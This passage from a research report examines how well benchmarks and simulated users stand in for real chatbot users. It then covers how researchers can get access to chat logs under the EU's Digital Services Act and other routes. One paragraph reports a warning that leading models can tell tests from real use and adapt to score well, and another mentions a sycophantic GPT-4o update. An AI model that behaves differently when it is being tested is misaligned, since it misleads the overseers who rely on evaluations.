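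Part of the disagreement probably comes from the mix of tasks. Many benchmarks use competition-style puzzles, whereas only 18% of the programmers' work involved designing algorithms. When Chi and colleagues compared algorithm problems with work on websites and servers, the win rate changed substantially for 31% of the pairs of models, compared with only 7% when they compared Python with other languages. Some of these changes will be due to chance, because there were only about 260 votes per pair before the votes were split into these categories. If the mix of tasks is the main problem, benchmark builders could fix it by using more typical tasks, without collecting any votes.

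The votes and the benchmarks also measure different things. A benchmark tests whether code runs correctly, whereas programmers voted after a median of seven seconds, and nobody checked whether the code they accepted worked or was still there the next day. Fewer than 1% of suggestions led to a vote. The low correlations suggest that votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors are a better guide than the benchmarks to what programmers will accept, but the programmers' votes are too limited to show that the benchmarks were wrong about quality.

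### Simulated customers

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A second language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions, and software checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 recruited people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It looked better with most of the general-purpose models than it did with people. The table compares people with simulated customers played by GPT-4o.

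| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. Simulators also politely try something else when something goes wrong, whereas people complain. An agent that has interacted only with simulators therefore has little experience with vague or annoyed customers.

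Simulated users also tend to rate agents too favorably. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it slightly underestimated how often the agent completed the task. The benchmark's automated marking wasn't reliable either, since people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A standard simulator produces a single success rate, so it can't show this difference. Across 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, the agent was at fault in 49% of the simulated ones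 but only about 24% of the human ones, where the person more often misunderstood or left something out.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that the agent's success rates with American participants differed from those with simulators by an average of 15.1 points across six levels of difficulty. This overstates the gap, because the team set each task's difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulator. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so its success rate on the "0%" group would rise if those tasks were run again. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, even rerunning the same simulator would produce an average gap of about 8.6 points. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem, since both groups drew on the same tasks.

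Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's success rates across groups of people and found an average gap of 8.1 points across levels of difficulty. Their best simulator by this measure, GPT-4o, had a gap of 9.6 points. So a simulator that writes nothing like a customer can still predict roughly which kinds of task the agent will complete, almost as well as a second group of people would.

### Customers who lose interest

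Role-players pursue the goals in their instructions, so their behaviour can't show whether a real customer would have given up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) draws on 2,790 live conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the writer seemed to buying.

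Customers who never bought resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the messages the simulator wrote for them. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of their real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. For customers who did buy, the simulator was nearly right. Chen concludes that simulators fail to reproduce people losing interest, and that better instructions won't solve this. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut its average error to a fifth of what it had been, but the simulated customers still seemed keener than the real non-buyers and now seemed more reluctant than the real buyers.

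Even a perfect simulator would look too keen beside customers who don't buy and too reluctant beside those who do. Suppose that at some point in a chat, half of all customers are about to say "not now" and never buy, and the other half are about to ask the price and then buy. If nothing in the chat so far reveals which customers have decided to buy, the most accurate simulator will ask the price half the time, which is more often than the non-buyers and less often than the buyers. The original simulator was too keen in both groups, which is a real fault, but a simple instruction removed most of it. Chen's data therefore support a warning about simulators used without such an instruction better than they support the claim that simulators can't walk away.

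### Reacting to the right thing

A simulator can also disagree about as often as real users but for different reasons. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Several language models then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared how often real and simulated users pushed back:

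$$D = (s_C - s_E) - (r_C - r_E)$$

Here $s$ is the simulator's rate of pushback and $r$ is the real users' rate, after a challenge ($C$) or an endorsement ($E$). A simulator that pushes back 10 percentage points too often in both cases still gets $D = 0$, because the excess cancels out. A negative $D$ means that the simulator is less sensitive than real users to whether the chatbot agrees with it.

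| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna argued with the chatbot just as often when the chatbot agreed with it as when the chatbot disagreed. Its pushback depended far more on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed the belief Luna was supposed to hold, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if that belief was correct and 58% if it was wrong. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time.

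This is a serious flaw in tests of sycophancy, where a simulated user presses the model to change its answer. Luna would press mainly when the model was wrong, so a model could pass by getting its facts right, without encountering the confident, mistaken user to whom a sycophantic model would give in.

The size of Luna's shortfall is uncertain. A language model labelled the replies and no human checked the labels. When Huang used two other models as judges, one gave a $D$ near zero. Luna also often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", and if 30% to 50% of those replies count as pushback, $D$ shrinks from −12 points to between −5 and −8. Huang tested the Claude simulators on only 200 conversations, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The results still show that researchers can't assume one simulator behaves like another, even when both come from the same company.

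A language model can rank search systems well even when it imitates searchers poorly, because judging relevance doesn't require writing like a searcher. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model judged which search results were relevant, and the ranking of search systems based on its judgments closely matched one based on assessments from NIST, the US standards institute. Kendall's tau was 0.91, which means that about 95% of all pairs of systems were in the same order. When the same model played a searcher, it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that theirs did.

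Conversations are harder to rank than search results. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 maths tutoring and document writing conversations to compare simulators' ratings of AI assistants with people's. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. That is good enough to separate strong assistants from weak ones, but not to choose between two of similar quality.

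### Simulators trained on real conversations

Chatbots make unconvincing simulated users, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, so they trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side. When UserLM replaced an ordinary simulator in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute the drop to UserLM simulating users more realistically.

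But a lower score is weak evidence of realism, because a simulator can also lower the score by explaining the task badly. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of UserLM on their customer-service tasks and combined its style, behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. UserLM scored 62.0, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model and 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. The other three specialised models also scored well below 76. UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

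In ordinary chat, simulators trained on real users resemble them more closely than role-playing models do. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compared the two approaches on stored conversations and found the trained simulator closer to real users in its punctuation, typing errors, sentiment and message length, and in when it ended the conversation. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes UserLM-2.0, whose training began with WildChat. It produces 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations still beat it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering the whole task.

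*ChatBench* (2025) tested whether a simulator can predict how accurately people answer questions with an AI system's help, which may differ from how accurately the system answers alone. The people were participants in a user study, so this too is a comparison with a controlled setting. An untrained simulator greatly overestimated their accuracy because it didn't make their mistakes. After training on the participants' conversations about 237 questions, the simulator produced results closer to theirs on 159 other questions, and it predicted their results better than the AI system's solo scores did.

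These results suggest that training on real conversations narrows the gap between simulated and real users for similar conversations, but there is little sign so far that the benefit carries over to different tasks. Showing a simulator a few examples is less effective. When Huang gave Luna real replies from similar situations, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to real users', but it still didn't distinguish a challenge from an endorsement. In a small trial by Zhou and colleagues, instructions based on their findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

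### Checking a simulator requires real users

To find out whether a simulator resembles a product's users, a researcher has to compare it with those users. The Center for Humane Technology points out that this comparison requires the chat logs that researchers lack.

Researchers usually have to rely on data from earlier studies. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), for example, checked a new simulator against 483 of the customer-service conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, the conversations in *SimulatorArena*, and 5,284 conversations from the PRISM study. None of these sets is a product's log, so a simulator could match all three perfectly and still imitate only people taking part in research.

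The circle isn't complete, because checking a simulator takes less data than replacing it. Suppose a researcher runs a simulator on a large number of tasks, $N$, and has people do a small random sample of them, $n$. The simulator's average can then be corrected by its error on the sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{s}_n)$$

Here $\bar{s}_N$ is the simulator's average result on all the tasks, and $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{s}_n$ are the averages for people and for the simulator on the sampled ones. The correction removes the simulator's average bias, whatever its cause. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between people's results and the simulator's on the same task. If the two vary equally and $N$ is very large, the variance of the estimate is $2(1-\rho)$ times what it would be with the same number of people and no simulator. With $\rho = 0.7$, 60 people give as precise an estimate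 as 100 would without a simulator. With $\rho = 0.3$, it would take 140 people to match those 100, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulator.

Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Outsiders can do this with recruited participants, but only the company can draw the sample from its own users. The results of this check can also go out of date. Luna and Sol reacted differently to the same conversations, and Huang used both through services that didn't allow a particular version to be fixed, so a simulator that passes the check may later be replaced by a different version.

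Simulated conversations may also change how the tested model behaves. The Center for Humane Technology warns that leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt to do well on the tests. Simulated messages may be easy to detect, since a classifier in *AutoSim* could pick out the simulated message about 88% of the time when given one real message and one simulated one.

| Question | Best available substitute | Evidence |
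|---|---|---|
| Does a feature such as voice make conversations more emotional? | A trial that assigns the feature at random | The trial with MIT contradicted the pattern in ChatGPT's logs |
| Does heavy use cause dependence? | A trial that also randomises how long people talk | Trial and logs agreed on a correlation, but neither randomised time |
| Which coding model will programmers accept? | Chatbot Arena votes on coding prompts | Rank correlation of 0.62, from at most ten models (Chi and colleagues) |
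| How often will an agent succeed with customers? | Recruited role-players, with simulators for a first pass | 63.6% with role-players and up to 77.8% with simulators; neither compared with real customers (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Does an agent serve some groups worse than others? | Participants from those groups | An 11-point gap between dialects that one simulator can't show (Seshadri and colleagues) |
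| Which search system gives the most relevant results? | A language model acting as judge | Kendall's tau of up to 0.91 with NIST (*AutoSim*) |
| How well do people do with an AI system's help? | Participants, or a simulator trained on their conversations | Training brought the simulator closer on new questions (*ChatBench*) |
| How do users react when a model disagrees with them? | Public logs, or a simulator already checked against them | Real users differed by 12 points and simulators by 0 to 20 (Huang) |
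| What happens to the few heaviest users? | None that is adequate | About 11 people per group in the top tenth of the trial with MIT |

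## Contracts, laws and proposals that govern access

A few hundred real conversations can be enough to check a simulator or a controlled study, but outsiders can get them only with the company's permission, the users' help or a legal right. European law now includes a legal right for researchers to access some of ChatGPT's data, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any request under that law for any company's internal data.

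### Why companies withhold the data

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't want strangers to read, and removing the name from a conversation about a divorce or an illness may not hide who wrote it. Nicholas adds that companies have a commercial reason to withhold logs, because a competitor with enough of a model's answers could copy it for much less than the original cost to build. Logs may also show people using a product for unsavoury purposes. Records that help researchers find harm can also help plaintiffs prove it, and the Raine family and the New York Times are already suing OpenAI.

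These reasons justify withholding some kinds of data more than others. Copying a model takes a great many of its answers, so releasing millions of conversations creates that risk, while releasing the average result of an A/B test creates almost none. Privacy is a strong reason to protect text but a weak reason to withhold percentages. Embarrassment and legal risk apply to all kinds of data, and are probably greatest for an experiment in which one version of a model left people worse off.

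Companies also let some people outside their staff read chats. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the internal name Project Lily. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used it for and where they may live.

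OpenAI says its Privacy Filter model strips out personal information first, but warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company didn't answer before the article came out, but later pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers for users who have switched the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

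These programmes make it hard to argue that conversations are too sensitive for any outsider to read, but they don't show that researchers should get the same conversations on the same terms. Contractors answer the company's questions for its purposes, whereas independent researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers. Some users would object to either group reading their conversations.

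Constantin also cites *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an organisation has to inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. The same duty would presumably apply to a company that shared chats with researchers. The company could meet it for new chats with a clear notice, but old logs are harder because users wrote them before seeing the notice.

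### What terms of service forbid

Terms of service restrict what researchers may do with a model, so they affect the controlled studies meant to make up for missing deployment data. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Several clauses could cover research on how people react to AI outputs.

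| What the terms restrict | Company | Research it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Anthropic | Labelling users' moods in donated chats |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, with the same exceptions | OpenAI | Studies of how employees or students react |
| Classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | OpenAI | Finding out which users are most susceptible to flattery |
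| Passing a chatbot off as a human | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek | Experiments that compare human and AI partners |
| Products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair decisions | Anthropic | Experiments on persuasion |

Researchers often can't tell whether a clause applies to a particular study. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. This is different from claiming that the AI was human, but a cautious university lawyer might not want to rely on the difference. With Anthropic's approval, Oxford researchers used Claude to rate users' feelings in the company's 2026 pilot. A team that wanted to do the same with donated chats would have to work out for itself whether the clause on emotions allowed it. OpenAI permits work on national security with its "review and approval", but Davidson and colleagues found no direct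 link to a way of requesting it.

They analysed documents and didn't interview researchers, so they can't say how many studies the terms have stopped. Companies may rarely enforce these clauses against academics. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by running a downloadable model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama, but participants then aren't using the same product as the public.

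Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly allow genuine research, including on sensitive topics, if it has ethical oversight. Such oversight can fail, as when the University of Zurich approved the secret experiment on Reddit. But the current terms also protect people poorly, because they discourage careful researchers more than careless ones. The addendum would make experiments easier to run, but it would not give researchers access to any company's logs.

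### How the Digital Services Act came to cover ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, and its Article 40 requires those services to give data to researchers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

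Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU. But much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) regards the status of ordinary chat as unsettled. The paper argues that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

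Someone can talk to ChatGPT about their marriage for months without triggering a web search. If the rules exclude ordinary chat like this, researchers could study how people respond to cited news stories but not how they respond to flattery.

The DSA also covers AI features inside services the Commission had already designated. Google submitted a risk assessment for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, before launching them in the EU (MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*). In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Claude is neither designated nor part of a designated service, so Article 40 gives researchers no right to data about it.

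### Who can apply, and for what

Article 40 has one route for public data and another for internal data. Researchers apply to the company for public data under Article 40(12). Guidance from the European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need.

Researchers have had some success in enforcing this route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making access to public data too difficult. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) explains that X has since committed to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data* (Tech Policy Press) reports that a court has also confirmed that researchers can sue for access where they are based. These developments matter a lot for studying social media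 posts, but chats are mostly private, so the public route may supply little beyond conversations that users have published.

Article 40(4) covers internal data and has a longer procedure. Applicants must also belong to a research institution, although they need not be based in the EU. They apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. A coordinator in the researcher's own country can assess the application first, but the coordinator in the country where the company is established makes the decision. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves the application, it grants the applicant "vetted researcher" status and sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data, according to its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

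The company can then challenge the request under Irish law, ask for amendments or go to mediation, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. It can raise trade secrets and confidentiality at this stage, because the law protects both (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The detailed rules are in a delegated act, a supplementary law that the Commission adopted in July 2025. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the parties use the portal to communicate, not to deliver the data.

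The research must concern a systemic risk to the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors, or people's physical and mental wellbeing. A study of whether a warmer chatbot makes lonely people more dependent should qualify, but one on whether thumbs-up ratings are a good training signal might not, unless the researchers could tie bad ratings to one of these harms.

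Experimental results are the most valuable data the vetted route might supply. Researchers asked for data on companies' A/B tests while the EU was drawing up the rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS. In November, Victor Alamercery of the European Commission told a meeting in Paris that the route covers individual users' exposure to content and the results of algorithm tests (Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*). Nobody has yet established whether those tests include a comparison between two versions of ChatGPT.

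Researchers also have to request specific data without knowing exactly what a company holds. Companies must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller described the existing ones as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Even successful applicants would have to trust that the company had given them complete and accurate records. Alamercery acknowledged this problem and suggested checking the data against transparency reports, advertising registers and court documents.

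### What applicants have obtained

According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, with AI features among the topics. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no applicant had obtained access by then. On 16 September, Bruns wrote that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications.

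Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* announces only that the group has applied for access, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken an application for an approval. In February 2024, on the day the rules were due to take effect, AlgorithmWatch had also requested data about chatbots and the European elections. The procedure didn't start working until 20 months later, long after the vote.

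One rejected application shows how demanding the conditions are. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), researchers describe applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. The Irish coordinator rejected the application about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026, because it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the coordinator found that the researchers hadn't sufficiently proved their independence from commercial interests or their ability to keep the data secure.

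Delays in granting access matter more for chatbots than for most services. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only days. Researchers who applied for data when it was released would have waited nearly four months for a first answer, and by then the useful records would have been in an archive, if OpenAI had kept them. A regulator should still be strict before it lets anyone see private records, and coordinators are now writing guidance that may help later applicants.

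On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA that will look at the range of services the law covers (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)). Bruns points out that the law has no category for very large AI services, which is why ChatGPT had to count as a search engine. A new category could settle whether ordinary chat is covered, but the evaluation isn't due to finish until November 2027.

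US policy had produced nothing comparable when Nicholas wrote in August 2024. Companies had voluntarily committed to the White House to disclose their products' capabilities, limitations and safety measures. These disclosures don't show how people use or react to a chatbot, and Nicholas suggested adding information on use.

### Donation tools

Nicholas wants AI companies to help users donate their chats, for example with an option in the product to "share your data with researchers". Donors would not have to export and upload a file, and the option could let them leave out sensitive conversations.

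A button for donating chats wouldn't make donors typical of all users. A company could help researchers measure the difference by showing the button to a random sample of users and publishing how donors' use of the AI compared with that of people who declined. Donated chats also contain information about friends, patients and colleagues who never agreed to share it, so researchers would still have to remove identifying details.

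A donation tool could also supply data that no export contains, such as a record from the company of which experiments the donor had been in and which version it had assigned them in each. Researchers could then make randomised comparisons among donors, provided people agreed to donate before the company assigned them a version.

The order matters because the assigned version can affect who donates. Suppose again that 20% of users are lonely, but that everyone decides whether to donate after using their assigned version. If lonely users are twice as likely as others to donate after using the warmer version, but equally likely after using the colder one, a third of the warmer version's donors will be lonely, compared with a fifth of the colder version's. Comparing the two groups of donors would then make it look as if the warmer version caused loneliness, when it only changed who donated.

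### Transparency reports

Companies could instead publish regular totals on how people use their products in areas such as health and education. Nicholas illustrates the need for these with Google's decision in 2024 to stop Gemini answering questions about elections. Studies had found that chatbots often got election facts wrong, so the decision may have prevented misinformation, but it may also have made it harder for people to learn how to vote. Outsiders couldn't judge which effect was larger without knowing how many people had been asking Gemini such questions.

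Totals pose little risk to privacy, but a company can choose methods that make it look good. To counter this, the DSA requires independent audits of companies' risk assessments, and some auditors disagree with their clients. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that an auditor rejected Pornhub's reasons for not verifying ages across the site and rated it non-compliant.

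Google's 2026 assessment added risks involving people who use AI when thinking about suicide or who show signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This helps show what the company takes seriously. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Reports could be more useful to researchers if they gave the mix of conversations and the rate of each reaction by model version.

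### Direct access and shared queries

Nicholas's third proposal is to give researchers access to the logs themselves, or to run queries for them, as Anthropic did in its pilot. He accepts that direct access carries serious privacy risks and suggests two technologies that may reduce them. One is a data clean room, a secure system where researchers can analyse records but take out only approved results. The other is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person.

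For a count to which each person can add at most 1, a standard way to do this is to publish

$$\tilde{n} = n + \text{Lap}(1/\varepsilon)$$

Here $n$ is the true count, and $\text{Lap}(1/\varepsilon)$ is a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy and more noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise is between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. That makes no practical difference to a count of 125,000, but a count of 25 could come out anywhere from −5 to 55.

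Differential privacy hides the rare harms that researchers most need logs to find. Larger samples solve much of this problem, because the noise it adds to counts doesn't grow with the sample. A behaviour that occurs 25 times among 250,000 users should occur about 2,500 times among 25 million. An error of 30 could hide the first count but would hardly affect the second. Differential privacy only protects counts, so it doesn't make conversations safe to read.

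The shared query system that the Center for Humane Technology favours would resemble Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor the safety of medicines. Insurers and health systems keep their records on their own computers in a common format, run the agency's queries there and return mostly summary results. A version for chatbots could show whether a behaviour was more common with one company's model than another's, without requiring any company to hand over its conversations.

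Cost is one objection, since companies would have to convert their logs to a common format and keep doing so as products change. Insurance claims also use standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, while chat logs have no such codes for behaviors like flattering the user. Every company would therefore have to run the same classifier, and someone would have to check its labels against real conversations at each company. Unlike medical records, which show what happened to patients after they took a medicine, chat logs rarely show what happened to the user afterward.

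### A volunteer cohort

A long-term study of volunteers could connect people's chats to what happens to them later in life, which no other proposal would do on a large scale. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people and has followed their health for years, partly through their medical records. In a similar study of chatbot use, volunteers could share their conversations continuously, answer regular surveys and perhaps let researchers link their health or employment records.

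Such a study would be expensive. The trial by OpenAI and MIT paid each person $100 for 28 days. At about $100 a month, paying 10,000 people would cost $12 million a year, although volunteers who only share chats they would have had anyway might accept much less. The study's files would also be extremely sensitive, so researchers would probably have to work inside a secure system.

UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier on average than the British public, and volunteers for a chatbot study would differ from other users in their own ways. The chatbot study therefore couldn't reliably estimate how common a problem is, but it could track changes in the same people over time. Its size would also limit what it could find. If 0.07% of participants showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates for its users, a cohort of 10,000 would include about seven such people and a cohort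 of 500,000 about 350. Volunteers might also agree to be randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot, but the company would have to cooperate.

### Legal protection for research

Some researchers could collect more data if they didn't risk a lawsuit. Nicholas asks lawmakers to protect those who build scrapers and other tools that let consenting users donate data in ways the company hasn't authorised. A dishonest developer could call a tool for harvesting chats "research", which is a good reason to limit the protection to projects with informed consent, ethical review and proper security. X's commitment on scraping is similar but covers only public data on one platform.

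He also wants rules that let companies test privacy-preserving ways of sharing data without legal repercussions. That protection would give companies less reason to be careful, but lawmakers could reduce the problem by covering only tests whose safeguards a regulator had approved beforehand and by still letting users sue for negligence.

| Route | Data it could supply | Data still missing | Status in late 2026 |
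|---|---|---|---|
| Research that a company runs for outsiders | Counts of behaviour, sometimes by model version | Text, individuals over time, random assignment | One pilot at Anthropic, which hasn't decided whether to expand it |
| DSA, public data | Published chats and anything else openly visible | Private chats and most reactions | Duties for ChatGPT start by January 2027 |
| DSA, vetted access | Possibly reactions, use over time and test results | Outcomes outside the product, and perhaps chats without a web search | No approvals by mid-September; duties for ChatGPT start by January 2027 |
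| Donation tools built by companies | Text, ratings and history, plus experimental versions if companies add them | Everyone who doesn't donate | Proposed; donors rely on ordinary exports |
| Transparency reports | Totals by type of use, and possibly reaction rates | Text and individual histories | Some EU risk reports cover chatbot harms |
| Secure direct access | Text, reactions and linked accounts | Outcomes outside the product | Proposed |
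| Shared queries across companies | Comparable counts of behaviour and reactions | Text and outcomes outside the product | Proposed |
| Volunteer cohort | Text, history and later outcomes | People who don't volunteer, and random assignment unless a company helps | Proposed |
| Research addendum or legal protection | Easier experiments and donations | Anything only the company holds | Proposed, apart from X's commitment on public data |
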